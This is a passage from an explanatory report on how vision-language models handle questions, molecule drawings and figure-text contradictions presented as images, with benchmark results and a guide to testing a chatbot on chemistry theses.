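| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 30.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3 | 90.9 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 83.0 | 80.7 |
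| GPQA (graduate science) | 81.3 | 80.1 | 43.8 | 35.0 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 96.3 | 95.5 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia pages) | 97.5 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 51.9 | 77.3 | 53.3 | 70.8 | 49.4 | 61.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower on the maths problems when they were presented as images instead of text, while the other two models lost nothing. Details of the format can matter more than the switch to an image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the maths problems when the image contained both the problem and the instructions, but 4.5% when the instructions were typed.

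Every model tested on the research papers did better with images of the real pages than with text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because real PDF pages resemble the models' training data. But GPT-5.2 also scored 70.9% on images of the papers' plain text, so the original page design explains only about 6 of the 25 points it gained from the real page images. Something in the text version may have lowered the models' scores.

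The Wikipedia screenshots lowered most scores, but the wording in the screenshots sometimes differs from the text version, so the content was not always the same. When the team rendered the original passages as images and gave the instructions as text, accuracy was 5.1 points higher on average than with text alone. The main comparison for research papers leaves out questions that depend on tables or figures, so it measures how well models use text shown in images.

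Changing the font changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and a font that imitates handwriting lowered it the most. Two models transcribed samples in this font with word error rates of only 0.9% to 6.1%, and their transcription mistakes did not predict which questions they got wrong. Most models kept their accuracy when the images were shrunk to half size but did much worse at smaller sizes.

Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font. They used different fonts. They also told the models to reason step by step, which may have made the models less sensitive to the form of the question.

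### Shorter answers to pictured questions

Sun and colleagues classified 5,245 wrong answers and concluded that images cause more reading and calculation errors but leave reasoning largely intact. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% with text, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The evidence on calculation is weak because the difference did not hold up when the team compared errors within the same model and benchmark.

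There is better evidence that some models skip the working-out when the question is an image. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and needs to know how fast to walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given the text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that 6 miles and one hour remained, and correctly answered 6. Given the image, it answered 12 without any working-out. Its replies to the maths problems averaged 617 characters with text and 32 with images.

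Skipping the working cannot fully explain the lower scores on images. InternVL3-8B scored 35 points lower when the same problems were presented as images instead of text, although its replies to the images were slightly longer.

Both models still scored higher when the team added "Please think step-by-step" to the image. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 30.7% to 87.0% and InternVL3-8B from 42.5% to 70.6%.

Sun and colleagues propose further training as a remedy. They collected a model's own correct solutions to text problems, paired each with an image of the same problem, and trained the model on the pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B then solved 92.7% of the maths problems from images and 94.1% from text.

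The gap can shrink mainly because a model does worse on text. After the same kind of training on MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on that test shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5. Its text accuracy fell from 78.4% to 72.2%, while its image accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

Transcribing the image in a separate first step is less reliable. On the maths problems, it raised InternVL3-8B's score from 42.5% to 87.9% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.5% to 68.2%. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that converting pictured text with OCR does not remove the gap.

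Models handle pictures of words better than pictures of things. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of what they name, such as playing cards for the word "cards". All 42 models did worse, by an average of 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 points for the others. The loss was much smaller when the team used pictures of the written words instead. Two people who checked a sample of the pictures identified about 90% of them correctly, so ambiguous pictures may account for part of the gap.

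### Molecules as drawings and as SMILES

A drawing of a molecule uses its own notation, which a model must interpret rather than transcribe. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 3,200 multiple-choice questions from chess, chemistry, music and graph theory. Each question comes in two equivalent notations, which in chemistry are a SMILES text string and a drawing that RDKit made from it.

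The table gives chemistry accuracy for five of the models. The last column gives the percentage of questions in all four fields that a model answered the same way from text and from an image.

| Model | SMILES | Drawing | Both together | Same answer, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.6 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.1 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
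| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.5 | 55.9 | 60.9 | 44.7 |

In Tang and colleagues' chemistry tests, 19 of the 21 models scored higher when molecules were given as text strings (SMILES) than as drawings, although the paper says models often do as well with images as with text. GPT-5 made more than twice as many errors with drawings as with strings, even though the drawings were clean and it only had to choose among four options.

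Some agreement is due to chance. If a model's accuracy is $p_T$ with text and $p_I$ with images, and its two answers are independent, it will choose the same one of four options with probability

$$p_T\,p_I + \frac{(1-p_T)(1-p_I)}{3}$$

Chance agreement is the probability that both answers are right plus the probability that both are the same wrong option, assuming the model is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. Over all four fields, GPT-5 scored 80.4% with text and 63.2% with images, so its agreement would be about 53% by chance and about 83% at most. Its actual agreement was 62.7%, which is closer to chance than to the maximum.

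*ChemVTS-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses high-school exam questions in three forms. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on pictures of the whole question, 57.7% on text with separate pictures, and 81.1% on text with SMILES. These averages are a poor measure of the effect of the form because they cover different questions. All 445 questions exist as pictures, but only 95 have a SMILES version and, judging by the percentages, 163 have a version with text and separate pictures.

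The consistency scores are more useful because they compare answers to the same questions in different forms. On questions with both a picture and a SMILES version, GPT-5 was right in both forms or wrong in both 72.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.5% of the time. This measure is more lenient than SEAM's, since it counts two different wrong answers as consistent. GPT-5's consistency across all three forms was only 53.3%, but that figure appears to come from about 30 questions, judging by the percentages.

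Newer models also score differently on chemistry problems when a figure is given as text instead of an image, though not always in the same direction. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hard problems with several parts, supplying each figure either as an image or as a description the team wrote. Claude Opus 5 earned 53.8% of the marks with images and 61.5% with descriptions, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 23.2% and 29.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better with images, earning 48.5% compared with 46.5% with descriptions.

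When Claude answered one part at a time and received the correct result of the previous part, its result reversed, and it scored higher with images (64.9%) than with descriptions (61.7%). Some of the advantage of text may come from descriptions that pick out what matters in a figure. Guo and colleagues report scores but not how often the answers to the two formats agreed, so the number of answers that changed could be much larger than the gaps in scores.

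### When the page image and the text layer disagree

A chatbot often receives a PDF page as both an image and text, and faulty OCR can make the two disagree. Suppose a scanned page of the thesis names compound 14 as 3-chlorophenol, but the text layer has "8-chlorophenol". A six-membered ring has no position 8, so a model could recognise the mistake. If OCR had produced "2-chlorophenol", which is a real compound, the text alone would give no sign of an error. An OCR error, unlike a mistake by the author, is only in the text layer, so the model should follow the page image.

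Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested a similar conflict in *Which Source Wins?* to see whether models follow the chart or the text. They paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer to the same question, then blurred the charts or garbled the reports by deleting and replacing characters.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly followed the chart. Even when the chart was slightly blurred, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the report's answer 3.5% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14.4%, counting only answers that matched one of the two sources. Both switched to the report when the chart became hard to read. Garbling the report made little difference, since they were already mostly following the chart.

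The preference was different when the image contained only words. Ghosh and colleagues also paired an image of one arithmetic problem with the text of another. When both were legible, GPT-5.6 Luna answered the text problem in 60% to 66% of the cases where its choice was clear. A scanned paragraph is more like the image in this test than like a chart, so a model that relies on a chart over a report might still rely on the text layer over a scanned sentence.

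Earlier studies also give no single rule for whether models favour the image or the text. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several in which models relied too heavily on text when it conflicted with an image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found that the favoured source differed from model to model.

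Ghosh and colleagues did not use the text layer of a PDF, and their chart prompt told the models that the sources conflicted. A chatbot reading a scanned thesis gets no such warning, and one wrong digit in an otherwise clean sentence is harder to notice than random garbling. Both newer models ran with little or no reasoning, so a chatbot that reasons at length might choose differently.

A user who suspects bad OCR can export the page as an image and upload that instead. The image has no text layer, so it doesn't carry over the faulty characters.

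## Whether models notice that a figure contradicts the text

A model can read both a drawing and a sentence well and still miss that they disagree. Suppose Scheme 4 on page 87 of a thesis shows compound 14 as 3-chlorophenol, but page 140 gives the melting point of "4-chlorophenol (14)". The student made this mistake, so a cleaner text layer would not remove it. A careful examiner would ask which page is right, but a chatbot that misses the conflict will answer from one page, and the user won't learn that the thesis contradicts itself.

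A figure contradicts the text when it shows something other than what the caption or body text says. *FMMD* (2026), a collection of published peer reviews, lists several kinds of contradiction that reviewers report. The numbers or trends may differ, the text may describe something not in the figure, the experimental conditions may not match, or the text may cite a figure that does not support its claim.

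Such errors are common in unpublished work. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found that reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency between text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of them.

Tests of whether models notice that a figure contradicts the text differ mainly in how much help the model gets. In some, the model receives the figure and the claim to compare. In others, it is told that there is an error and has to identify it. In the hardest, it receives only the document, as when a user asks a chatbot to check a thesis.

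### Comparing a given claim with a given figure

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *THEMIS*, tested 16 models on signs of fraud in scientific papers. Most of the 4,054 questions are about manipulated images, but 300 are about whether a figure matches its text. The team took figures from 150 biomedical papers, along with each figure's caption and a related sentence, and altered the text. In 60 cases they changed one to three numbers, and in 90 they replaced trend words with their opposites, such as "increase" with "decrease". They altered only words and numbers that were not printed in the figure, so a model could not find the error by matching characters.

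The model is given the figure and the text and picks one of four answers: a wrong number, a wrong trend, no inconsistency, or not sure. If it reports an inconsistency, it also lists the sentences that are wrong. The last column of the table gives the F1 score for that list.

| Model | Correct verdict (%) | Locating the wrong sentence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 66.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.3 | 12.3 |
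| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.7 | 27.4 |

Half of the 300 items appear to be unaltered, so a model that always answered "no inconsistency" would get 50% of the verdicts right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below that, so they must have rejected some correct captions or declined to judge them. Gemini was still the best at locating the wrong sentences. Telling GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its verdict score to 66.0% but slightly lowered its score for locating the error.

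Whether models notice a contradiction also depends on the kind of error. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with over 469,000 claims about scientific figures. To make false medical claims, the team had a model alter true ones, and they discarded claims that a model could check from the caption alone. The best scores were 85.8% on simple changes but 61.6% on harder ones, such as moving a finding to a neighbouring part of the brain. Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself, because agreement between independent experts on the medical claims was only 65.4%. The models were also small or old, and the strongest were GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini.

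*CrossCheck-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on conflicts between images and text. Most recognised individual items well but failed when they had to combine several clues to notice the conflict. A model could likewise read the drawing of compound 14 on page 87 and its name on page 140 correctly but never compare them.

### Finding an error that the question announces

MMIR, a 2025 test, uses synthetic errors inserted into web pages, slides and posters. According to Selch and colleagues, such errors are often obvious and unlike real ones.

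PRISMM-Bench collects errors that human reviewers found in papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. It started with 18,009 reviews and kept only those of papers that were rejected or withdrawn and whose authors had not replied to the reviewers, because authors usually correct such errors when they reply. A language model picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies, and people checked these against the papers, which left 384 inconsistencies in 353 papers. About 22% are between a figure and the text, and 24% are within a single figure. The rest involve other combinations, including tables and equations.

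Each question has four possible answers. In one task, the model has to identify the inconsistency, in another choose how to correct it, and in a third pick the two visual elements that conflict. For the first two tasks, the model is given the relevant excerpts, the full pages they come from, or the whole paper. The 21 models' average scores ranged from 27.8% to 53.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each of four models correctly identified the inconsistency.

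| Model | Excerpts | Full pages | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8 | 58.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 54.7 | 39.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | 51.8 | 45.8 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 25.0 | 26.6 |

Accuracy fell as the models received more of the paper, except for Gemma's, which was close to chance throughout. The drop from full pages to the whole paper is hard to interpret because the team combined all the pages into five large images, which may have reduced the detail in each page. Some of the drop could therefore come from difficulty reading the pages rather than searching them.

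Reasoning helped. GPT-5 averaged 53.9% with high reasoning and 44.0% with minimal reasoning. Turning off reasoning in the open model InternVL3.5-38B lowered its accuracy on the excerpts from 54.4% to 40.4%.

### Guessing from the wording

In an early version of PRISMM-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 57.6% of the inconsistencies without seeing any part of the paper, apparently because the right answers tended to differ from the wrong ones in length and phrasing.

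Rewriting the wrong answers did not solve the problem. The team then converted all the answers into JSON, a structured data format, with short fields for the evidence and the claim instead of full sentences. Gemini's score without the paper fell to 34.0%, still above 25%, so some hints probably remain.

A small study with eight experienced researchers shows how much the wording mattered. The researchers answered questions with full-sentence options, first without the paper and then with either excerpts or the whole paper. The table compares their scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the same questions, in percent.

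| | Without the paper | With excerpts | With the whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, full sentences | 27.5 | 77.5 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full sentences | 70.1 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, JSON | 37.3 | 65.8 | 37.8 |

With full sentences, Gemini seems to be better than the researchers at finding an error in a whole paper. But without the paper, Gemini did nearly as well, while the researchers scored close to chance. With JSON, seeing the whole paper raised Gemini's score by only half a point. The researchers' 65.0% is not directly comparable with Gemini's 37.8%, because they never saw the JSON version, which may also be harder to understand. Each of the researchers' scores with context comes from only 40 answers.

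### Reviewing a whole paper without a hint

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options and the warning in *When Figures Disagree with Text*. They selected 31 papers from PRISMM-Bench, each containing a contradiction that a reviewer had documented. The papers had a median length of 17 pages. In one, the caption of a diagram describes three set-ups for mixed, visual and textual input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into the set-up for text. The paper's text doesn't mention the conflict, so a model has to compare the diagram with the caption to find it.

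Six models received the page images and a prompt requesting a thorough, critical peer review that referred to figures where useful. The prompt also included the instruction "Do not assume the paper contains an error." Each model reviewed each paper several times, producing 1,445 reviews in total. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4, the latter also one of the six reviewers, graded the reviews without being shown which model had written them. A diagnosis counted only if both graders accepted it.

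| How far the review got | Share of reviews (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the flawed figure | 39.4 |
| Mentioned it without raising a concern | 34.2 |
| Raised a concern that the graders did not accept as the documented flaw | 23.2 |
| Accepted as diagnosing the contradiction | 3.3 |

Although 60.6% of the reviews mentioned the flawed figure, only 47 reviews (3.3%) were judged to have identified what was wrong with it. In a comparison with the nearest similar figure that had no documented flaw, reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9% of the time and the other figure 53.6% of the time. That difference could be chance, so a mention doesn't show that the model suspected a problem. A review that discusses a figure fluently is therefore weak evidence that the model compared the figure with the text.

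In about half of the reviews, the team drew a border around either the flawed figure or an unrelated one. The border made no real difference to the diagnosis rate, which was 3.3% with it and 3.2% without. It surrounded the whole figure and did not indicate which detail to compare with which sentence.

### Which hints help

In a separate run with the same papers and models, Zhang and colleagues varied the input to find out what the models were missing. Each row of the table covers 186 reviews, one for each combination of model and paper.

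| What the model received | Raised a concern about the flawed figure (%) | Accepted diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Page images and a neutral request | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| The same, with an instruction to check every figure and table for contradictions | 23.1 | 7.0 |
| The same as the first row, with the flawed figure named | 82.3 | 20.4 |
| The figure named, with a request to check its consistency | 88.7 | 17.2 |
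| Extracted text only | 16.1 | 2.2 |

Naming the figure in the prompt raised accepted diagnoses from 4.3% to 20.4%, even though the prompt did not say that anything was wrong with the figure. A general instruction to look for contradictions added 2.7 points, but the margin of error runs from about −3 to +9 points, so it may not have helped. When the prompt already named the figure, also asking models to check for consistency did not help.

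That request did make the models claim more contradictions. Two other models, which were not told the documented flaws, judged only whether each review said that two parts of the paper conflict. With the neutral request, 22.6% of the reviews did. The share rose to 44.1% when the prompt named the figure and to 53.8% when it also asked about consistency. The extra claims in the last condition did not lead to more accepted diagnoses, so at least some were probably false alarms.

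Even when the figure was named, about four in five reviews missed the contradiction. Many of those reviews discussed the right part of the figure but criticised it for something else. For 14 papers, the team also gave the models a crop of the flawed element next to the conflicting text. The diagnosis rate was 15.5%, compared with 22.6% on the same papers when the figure was only named, but 14 papers are too few to tell whether the crop lowered the rate.

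Models diagnosed the contradiction more often when they were given page images, and more often still when the figure was also named. In 20 of the papers, the evidence for the contradiction was only in the drawing, such as the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. For these papers, the models diagnosed it in none of the 120 text-only reviews, in 1.7% of reviews with page images, and in 15.8% of reviews with page images and the figure named. In the other 11 papers, where the text also contained the evidence, the three rates were 6.1%, 9.1% and 28.8%.

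### Letting the model choose what to check

A user who asks for a general check usually doesn't know which figure is wrong, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could work this out. The model first listed the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims and ranked the three most worth checking. They then asked it to check those three for consistency. This used about twice as many tokens as a single review.

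Only 4.8% of these reviews were judged to have diagnosed the contradiction, about the same as with the neutral request. One reason is that the top three included the flawed figure in only 34.4% of runs. An important figure need not contain an error, and authors may well check their main results more carefully than a diagram of the set-up.

Even in the 64 runs where the top three included the flawed figure, the models diagnosed the flaw only 6.3% of the time, so poor selection does not explain all the failures. The same models diagnosed 20.3% of the same cases when the prompt named that one figure and asked about its consistency. Checking three figures at once may be harder than checking one, but the team did not plan this comparison and it covers few runs. The team also did not test ranking the figures by how likely each is to be wrong, or asking about each figure in a separate request.

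### How reliable the November results are

The graders probably accepted too many diagnoses. Two of the researchers checked 100 reviews without knowing which model had written them or what the graders had decided. The sample included 19 accepted diagnoses that they could judge, and both researchers confirmed only 10. If that proportion held for all 47 accepted diagnoses, the true rate would be about 1.7% instead of 3.3%. With a sample of only 19, however, the share of accepted diagnoses that are right could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

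The scoring may also have undercounted correct diagnoses. The graders could not settle 175 reviews, which count as failures. If all of them were correct, the rate would be 15.4%, but this is very unlikely, since neither of the checks that regraded such cases accepted more than a few. The scoring also gives no credit for finding a different, real contradiction. The researchers estimate that only 1.4% of the reviews that missed the documented flaw by criticising something else had found one.

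No human checked the reviews in the run with hints, so the comparison between 4.3% and 20.4% is sound only if the graders were about equally lenient in both conditions. A prompt that names the figure produces many more criticisms of it, which gives a lenient grader more chances to accept a wrong one. Still, only a large difference in leniency could explain the whole gap.

The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses.

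| Model | No hint, all 1,445 reviews (%) | Neutral request, second run (%) | Figure named, second run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 9.7 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.4 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without Sonnet, the rate in the first run was 0.8%. GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed figure in three quarters of its reviews but almost never identified the flaw. The three GPT models ran with little reasoning, which may have hurt their results, since reasoning helped a lot on PRISMM-Bench. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from only 31 reviews, so one review changes it by about 3 points.

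The sample is also narrow, since all 31 papers are about machine learning. Of the documented flaws, 18 conflict with what a reviewer would expect rather than with a specific statement in the paper. One supposed contradiction is doubtful because it is between a table that counts how often a search chose each option and a figure that shows how well the options performed, and these need not agree. The paper with this flaw accounts for 10 of the 47 diagnoses, and leaving it out lowers the rate to 2.7%.

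There is no human score to compare with. At least one reviewer found each flaw in the collection, but other reviewers of the same paper may have overlooked it.

### Newer models and other kinds of error

Models stronger than the six reviewers were already available when the study ran, and the team used several as graders. None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models read difficult charts far better than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they would probably diagnose more contradictions once they compared the right figure with the right sentence. It is less clear whether they would choose the right figure without help.

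*SciDocBench* (2026) offers a little evidence on whether models notice these contradictions. It tested 13 models on several kinds of work with scientific documents, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 62.6, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.0. On average, the models did comparatively well at verifying evidence and worst at perceiving the parts of a document (46.5) and extracting scientific information (51.2). This fits the finding that models do better when told where to look.

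Models can be much better at finding other kinds of error. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a single attempt, and Google's tool, which uses much more computation on each paper, found 89.7%. In the November study, Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed 2.9% of the figure-text contradictions. The results of the two studies are not directly comparable, because an error that invalidates a proof is more serious than a wrong arrow, and a tool for finding errors has a clearer task than a model writing a general review. Still, a chatbot's success with proofs does not guarantee that it will check the figures.

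Prompting a model to verify a manuscript can help it find errors in the text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test with 145 errors planted in manuscripts. Asking for verification raised the detection rate of two older open models from 12.1% to 22.2%. With an ordinary review prompt, the models never detected a reversed trend, and they found fewer errors when given the figures as well as the text, possibly because the extra images distracted them.

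### Asking a chatbot to check a document

If a user uploads the thesis, asks a chatbot to check it, and gets no complaint about Scheme 4, that is almost no evidence that Scheme 4 is correct, even if the chatbot gives a long and competent list of other problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals with expert judgements. It found that 71 to 76% of the points Claude Opus models raised were good, but that the models raised only 38 to 39% of the points they should have. A user who sees that most of the criticisms are right may wrongly conclude that the review is complete.

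Naming the figure is the best-supported way to help a model find contradictions. For example, "Compare Scheme 4 on page 87 with its caption and with every mention of compound 14" is a better request than "Check this thesis for inconsistencies". If a thesis contained ten contradictions, then at the rates in the second run, models would find fewer than one from a general request. They would find about two if the request named each flawed figure, or four to five with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

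Users don't know in advance which figures are flawed, so they would have to ask the chatbot about every one. Asking about each figure separately seems better than listing several in one request, given the weak result for three figures at once, but no study here has tested this on a whole document. Because checking every figure would also produce false alarms, the chatbot should quote the sentence behind each contradiction it reports and identify the part of the figure that conflicts with it, so that the user can check both.

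The model must also receive the pictures, and the Claude app leaves them out of a 200-page thesis. Without them, the model cannot detect that the drawing of compound 14 conflicts with the text on page 140, but it might still report contradictions. In the November study, 36.0% of the text-only reviews claimed that two parts of the paper conflict, compared with 22.6% of the reviews based on page images.

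For a single important figure, the user can check for a contradiction without relying on the chatbot to notice it. They can upload a crop of the drawing without the caption and ask what compound 14 is, then ask in a new chat what name the text uses for it, and compare the answers themselves. The first chat contains no text from which the model could copy a name. If the answers differ, the thesis may contain a contradiction or the model may have misread the drawing, and the user needs to check page 87 to find out which.

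## How to test a model on one's own documents

No known public test requires a model to find and read a drawing of a molecule in a long PDF, so a library that wants to use a chatbot on its chemistry theses cannot look up how often the answers will be right. The library can build its own test, and 50 items are enough for a rough result. Each item has a question about one drawing, the correct answer, and a note of where the drawing is and what it shows.

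For compound 14, the question is "Which compound is numbered 14 in Scheme 4?" and the answer is 3-chlorophenol, stored as a SMILES string. Two chemists should redraw each molecule independently and compare their drawings, because an error in the answer key would count against a model that read the drawing correctly.

### The seven conditions

The tester asks all 50 questions under seven conditions, always with the same wording and in a new chat. Only the attached material changes.

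| Condition | What the model receives | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | no document | the model guessed or remembered the answer |
| Text layer only | the extracted characters of the whole thesis | the text gives the answer away |
| Whole PDF | all 200 pages | the chatbot works in normal use |
| Right page | page 87 as a one-page PDF | the model can use the page once someone has found it |
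| Crop | an image of the drawing and its number | the model can read the drawing on its own |
| Edited crop | the same image with one atom changed | the model reads the drawing instead of assuming what it shows |
| Item removed | the whole PDF without compound 14 | the model can tell that the item is missing |

Three subtractions show where the errors come from, where $A$ is the accuracy in percent:

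$$\text{finding} = A_{\text{page}} - A_{\text{PDF}} \qquad \text{picking out} = A_{\text{crop}} - A_{\text{page}} \qquad \text{reading} = 100 - A_{\text{crop}}$$

The gold-page comparison, run on the library's own files, measures the loss from finding the page. The loss from picking out the right molecule includes errors such as choosing a neighbouring one on page 87. It also includes the effect of resolution, because a crop often gets more visual tokens than the same drawing on a full page. To separate these two effects, the tester can paint the other molecules on page 87 white and leave the page at its original size.

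The text-layer condition also helps detect upload problems. If a model does no better with the whole PDF than with the text layer alone, the page images probably never reached it, as happens in the Claude app with PDFs of more than 100 pages.

For the edited crop, the tester might replace "Cl" with "Br", which turns 3-chlorophenol into 3-bromophenol. Like the Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, this edit tests whether the model relies on what it expects, in which case it will still answer 3-chlorophenol. The new molecule should be chemically possible, or the model may "correct" it. Copying the new letters from elsewhere in the same scan makes the edit less conspicuous, and saving both crops with the same program keeps the image quality equal. Moving the chlorine to another corner is a harder test, because the model has to notice a changed position rather than a new label.

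A white rectangle over the drawing hides it in the page image, but any characters underneath stay in the text layer. To check that the item is gone, the tester should extract the text and search it for the number and the name. The tester should also remove any passage on another page that identifies compound 14.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Correct, out of 50 | Percent |
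|---|---|---|
| Question only | 4 | 8 |
| Text layer only | 7 | 14 |
| Whole PDF | 30 | 60 |
| Right page | 38 | 76 |
| Crop | 42 | 84 |
| Edited crop | 36 | 72 |
| Item removed (correctly reported as missing) | 34 | 68 |

With the whole PDF, the model loses 40 percentage points of accuracy: 16 in finding the page, 8 in picking out the drawing on that page, and 16 in reading it. Better page search alone would therefore raise accuracy to about 76%. Giving the model a cropped image of the drawing would raise it to 84%, but someone would have to find and crop every drawing.

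The seven items that the model answered from the text layer are poor evidence that it can read figures. The library should report the results with and without them.

Suppose 5 of the 14 wrong answers on the edited crops name the original compound. In those cases, the model either missed the change or answered from expectation. The other 9 are ordinary misreadings or notation errors. A stricter standard, which is harder to meet by guessing, counts a drawing as read only if the model gets both the original and the edited crop right.

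### How much of a difference could be chance

Fifty items are a small sample, and another 50 would give somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known accuracies and found that the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100%.

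Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 correct answers out of 50, it runs from about 46% to 72%. For 38 out of 50, it runs from about 63% to 86%. A perfect score on 50 items gives 93% to 100%.

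The difference between the whole-PDF and right-page scores may be real even though their intervals overlap, because both scores come from the same items and some drawings are hard under either condition. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing the results item by item, which removes much of this shared variation.

| | Right page: correct | Right page: wrong |
|---|---|---|
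| Whole PDF: correct | 28 | 2 |
| Whole PDF: wrong | 10 | 10 |

Only the 12 items whose result changed say anything about the difference. The model gained ten of them when it received the right page and lost two. If the page made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

$$p = \frac{2\,(1 + 12 + 66)}{2^{12}} = \frac{158}{4096} \approx 0.04$$

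If the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of items, $p$ would be about 0.09. The paired result is fairly good evidence that finding the page is a problem, but the true loss could plausibly be from about 3 to 29 points.

The evidence for the 8-point loss from picking out the drawing is weaker. If the model got six items right only with the crop and two only without it, $p$ would be about 0.29, so the difference could easily be chance. With 150 items and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to 6 and $p$ about 0.02. The library should also decide in advance which comparison matters most, because with seven conditions, at least one pair will probably differ by chance.

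These calculations assume that the items are independent. Ten drawings by the same student have the same handwriting and come from the same scanner, so 50 drawings from five theses give less information than 50 independent items. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error of one reading test three times as large. Using one drawing from each of 50 theses avoids the problem.

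### Repeating the questions

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A useful check is to run the whole-PDF condition twice without changing anything, to see how large a difference appears when there is no real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.

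Asking each question several times reduces the noise in the answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. Miller works out the effect for a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. With $K$ answers to each question, the variance falls to

$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

of its value with one answer. Three answers reduce it by 44%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. With 50 items, the standard error would fall from about 7.1 points to 5.3. Asking 100 items once would bring it down to 5.0, with fewer questions in total. New items are therefore worth more than repeats, although they also need a chemist's time, while repeats are cheap.

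The tester should average the answers to each question before calculating the error, since three answers to each of 50 questions are not 150 independent results. Developers can also make a model's answers vary less by lowering its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being measured and can widen the differences between questions.

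### Right answers with incomplete evidence

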